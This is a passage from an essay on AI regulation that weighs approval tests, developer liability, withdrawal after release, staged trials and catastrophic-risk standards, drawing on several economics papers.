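Whether mixing is a loophole depends on what the requirement is for. If the regulator cares about the average rate of harm across all users, the mixed service may deserve to pass. If the regulator wants to stop determined attackers, the mixture is less reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying until a request reaches the weaker model.

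The regulator can prevent this gaming by prohibiting all mixtures of failing services, but it then also refuses some services that meet the requirement. In the example with two tests, it would have to demand a combined score above 185, so it would refuse a single model that scored 90 on both, even though that model meets the original requirement. The regulator could instead replace the checklist with a weighted average, but then a strong result in one area can hide a dangerous weakness in another.

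With better access, the regulator could require the developer to serve only the model it registered. That would rule out services that route requests among several models, even if their developers had good reasons to do so.

When the condition holds, the licenses can work well. Singh and colleagues tested them on models that classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In the training photos, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model learned to rely on the background. A second model, trained to avoid this shortcut, earned the maximum license of 250 for an entry fee of 15, while the ordinary model never recovered its fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land. The test shows that the calculation can separate two known models, but it doesn't show how a company would respond to the incentive.

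### Liability and later withdrawal

A regulator can set a lower approval standard if developers lose most of the profit from unsafe models after approval. Suppose 5% of unsafe models pass, approval is worth $1 billion and applying costs $1 million. A developer with an unsafe model will stay away only if it expects to keep less than $20 million after passing. Liability for harm would have to take more than 98% of its profit, or the regulator would have to withdraw the model before it had earned 2%. If the profit came in evenly over a year, the regulator would have about a week to withdraw the model. If only 1% of unsafe models passed, it would have about five weeks.

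*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) examines how to combine approval, withdrawal and liability. In its model, the firm pays for tests before release, and everyone learns more once the product is in use. If a good product benefits only the firm, making the firm pay for all the harm from a bad one is enough to get it to test, release and withdraw its product exactly as a regulator would want.

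If a good product also benefits other people, full liability makes the firm give up too easily, because it bears all the harm but gets only part of the benefit. The best policy then combines approval and withdrawal standards with lighter liability. If the benefit to others is large enough, the regulator should drop liability and relax both standards to encourage testing.

Henry and colleagues argue that regulation roughly follows this pattern. Ordinary consumer products face liability but little prior approval, while new drugs face strict trials and liability is rare. Aircraft are in between. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of the checking of aircraft to manufacturers, and it certified Boeing's 737 MAX jet 394 days after its first flight. Two of the planes later crashed, even though Boeing could expect to pay heavily for any accident, so the threat of liability is not always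 enough.

AI may bring large benefits to people other than its developers, which would be a reason for lighter liability. But the model assumes that the regulator sees all the evidence before and after release. An AI developer sees signs of misuse in its own records first, and liability may give it a reason not to disclose them.

Withdrawal can also be costly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become clear only after they begin, when undoing them is expensive. They find that a regulator should sometimes commit not to review its decision later. This finding could apply to AI models that many businesses rely on. If the developer has let people download the model, withdrawing it may be impossible.

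### If the developer does not know its model's quality

The rule of cost divided by profit deters developers that know their models are unsafe, but AI developers often do not know whether their models are safe. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) analyzes applicants that can only assign a probability. If applying costs $1 million and approval would bring $1 billion in profit, a developer might apply even if it thought its model had only about a one in a thousand chance of being safe, so the regulator can infer almost nothing from its decision to apply.

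Shi and colleagues calculate how many approved products could be bad in the worst case. In the running example, the regulator would need a false-pass rate of about 0.02%, a fifth of the original limit of 0.1%, to guarantee that at least 80% of approved models are safe. It needs a limit this strict only if it has no idea how common unsafe models are. If half of all models are safe and nearly all of those pass, a false-pass rate of 0.1% makes an approved model 99.9% likely to be safe.

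Developers' attitudes to risk matter too. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that most companies dislike risk, which makes them less willing to gamble on a weak application. A company that is losing a race or close to bankruptcy may be more willing.

A developer can also be wrong about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that charging developers for harm fails when they are too optimistic and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Suppose a model would earn $500 million but has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A developer that puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only $100 million, so it releases the model. Charging ten times the harm would stop this developer, but it would also lead developers who judge the risk accurately to hold back models worth releasing.

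Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it allows wider release or withdraws the model. The regulator acts on its own view of the risk, so it doesn't need to know the developer's. As an example of a limited release, they cite Anthropic's April 2026 decision to restrict its Claude Mythos model to selected users.

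### When the harm would be catastrophic

Liability fails to deter developers if the harm would exceed what they can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer owns assets worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer expects to lose at most $500 million, so it will still release the model for a profit of $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers offered it, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate policies.

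Withdrawal also fails if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself. Henry and colleagues mostly assume that bad news builds up gradually, and acknowledge that after a single large accident the harm is already done. A limited trial may give no warning either. Guerreiro and colleagues model harm to others as proportional to the number of users. But a single malicious user could cause a disaster, and a small trial would probably not include that person.

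Profit is a poor guide to how strict a standard should be in these cases. Under the rule of cost divided by profit, a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing would face hardly any standard, however dangerous the model was. The rule sets the standard needed to deter a developer that knows its model is unsafe, without accounting for how many mistakes society can tolerate.

The regulator has to work out that number from the harm an unsafe model would do. Suppose half of all models are safe and worth $1 billion each to society, while approving an unsafe one would cause $10 trillion of damage. Approving the models that pass is worthwhile only if the false-pass rate is at most about 0.01%, ten times stricter than the profit rule requires. Twenty or even a thousand runs may not achieve this, because they can all share the same flaw. If there is a 1% chance that the testers' methods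 cannot draw out a model's dangerous abilities at all, the false-pass rate cannot fall much below 1%, however many tests the model passes. The regulator should then refuse the model until it has a different kind of evidence, even if no developer would knowingly submit an unsafe one.
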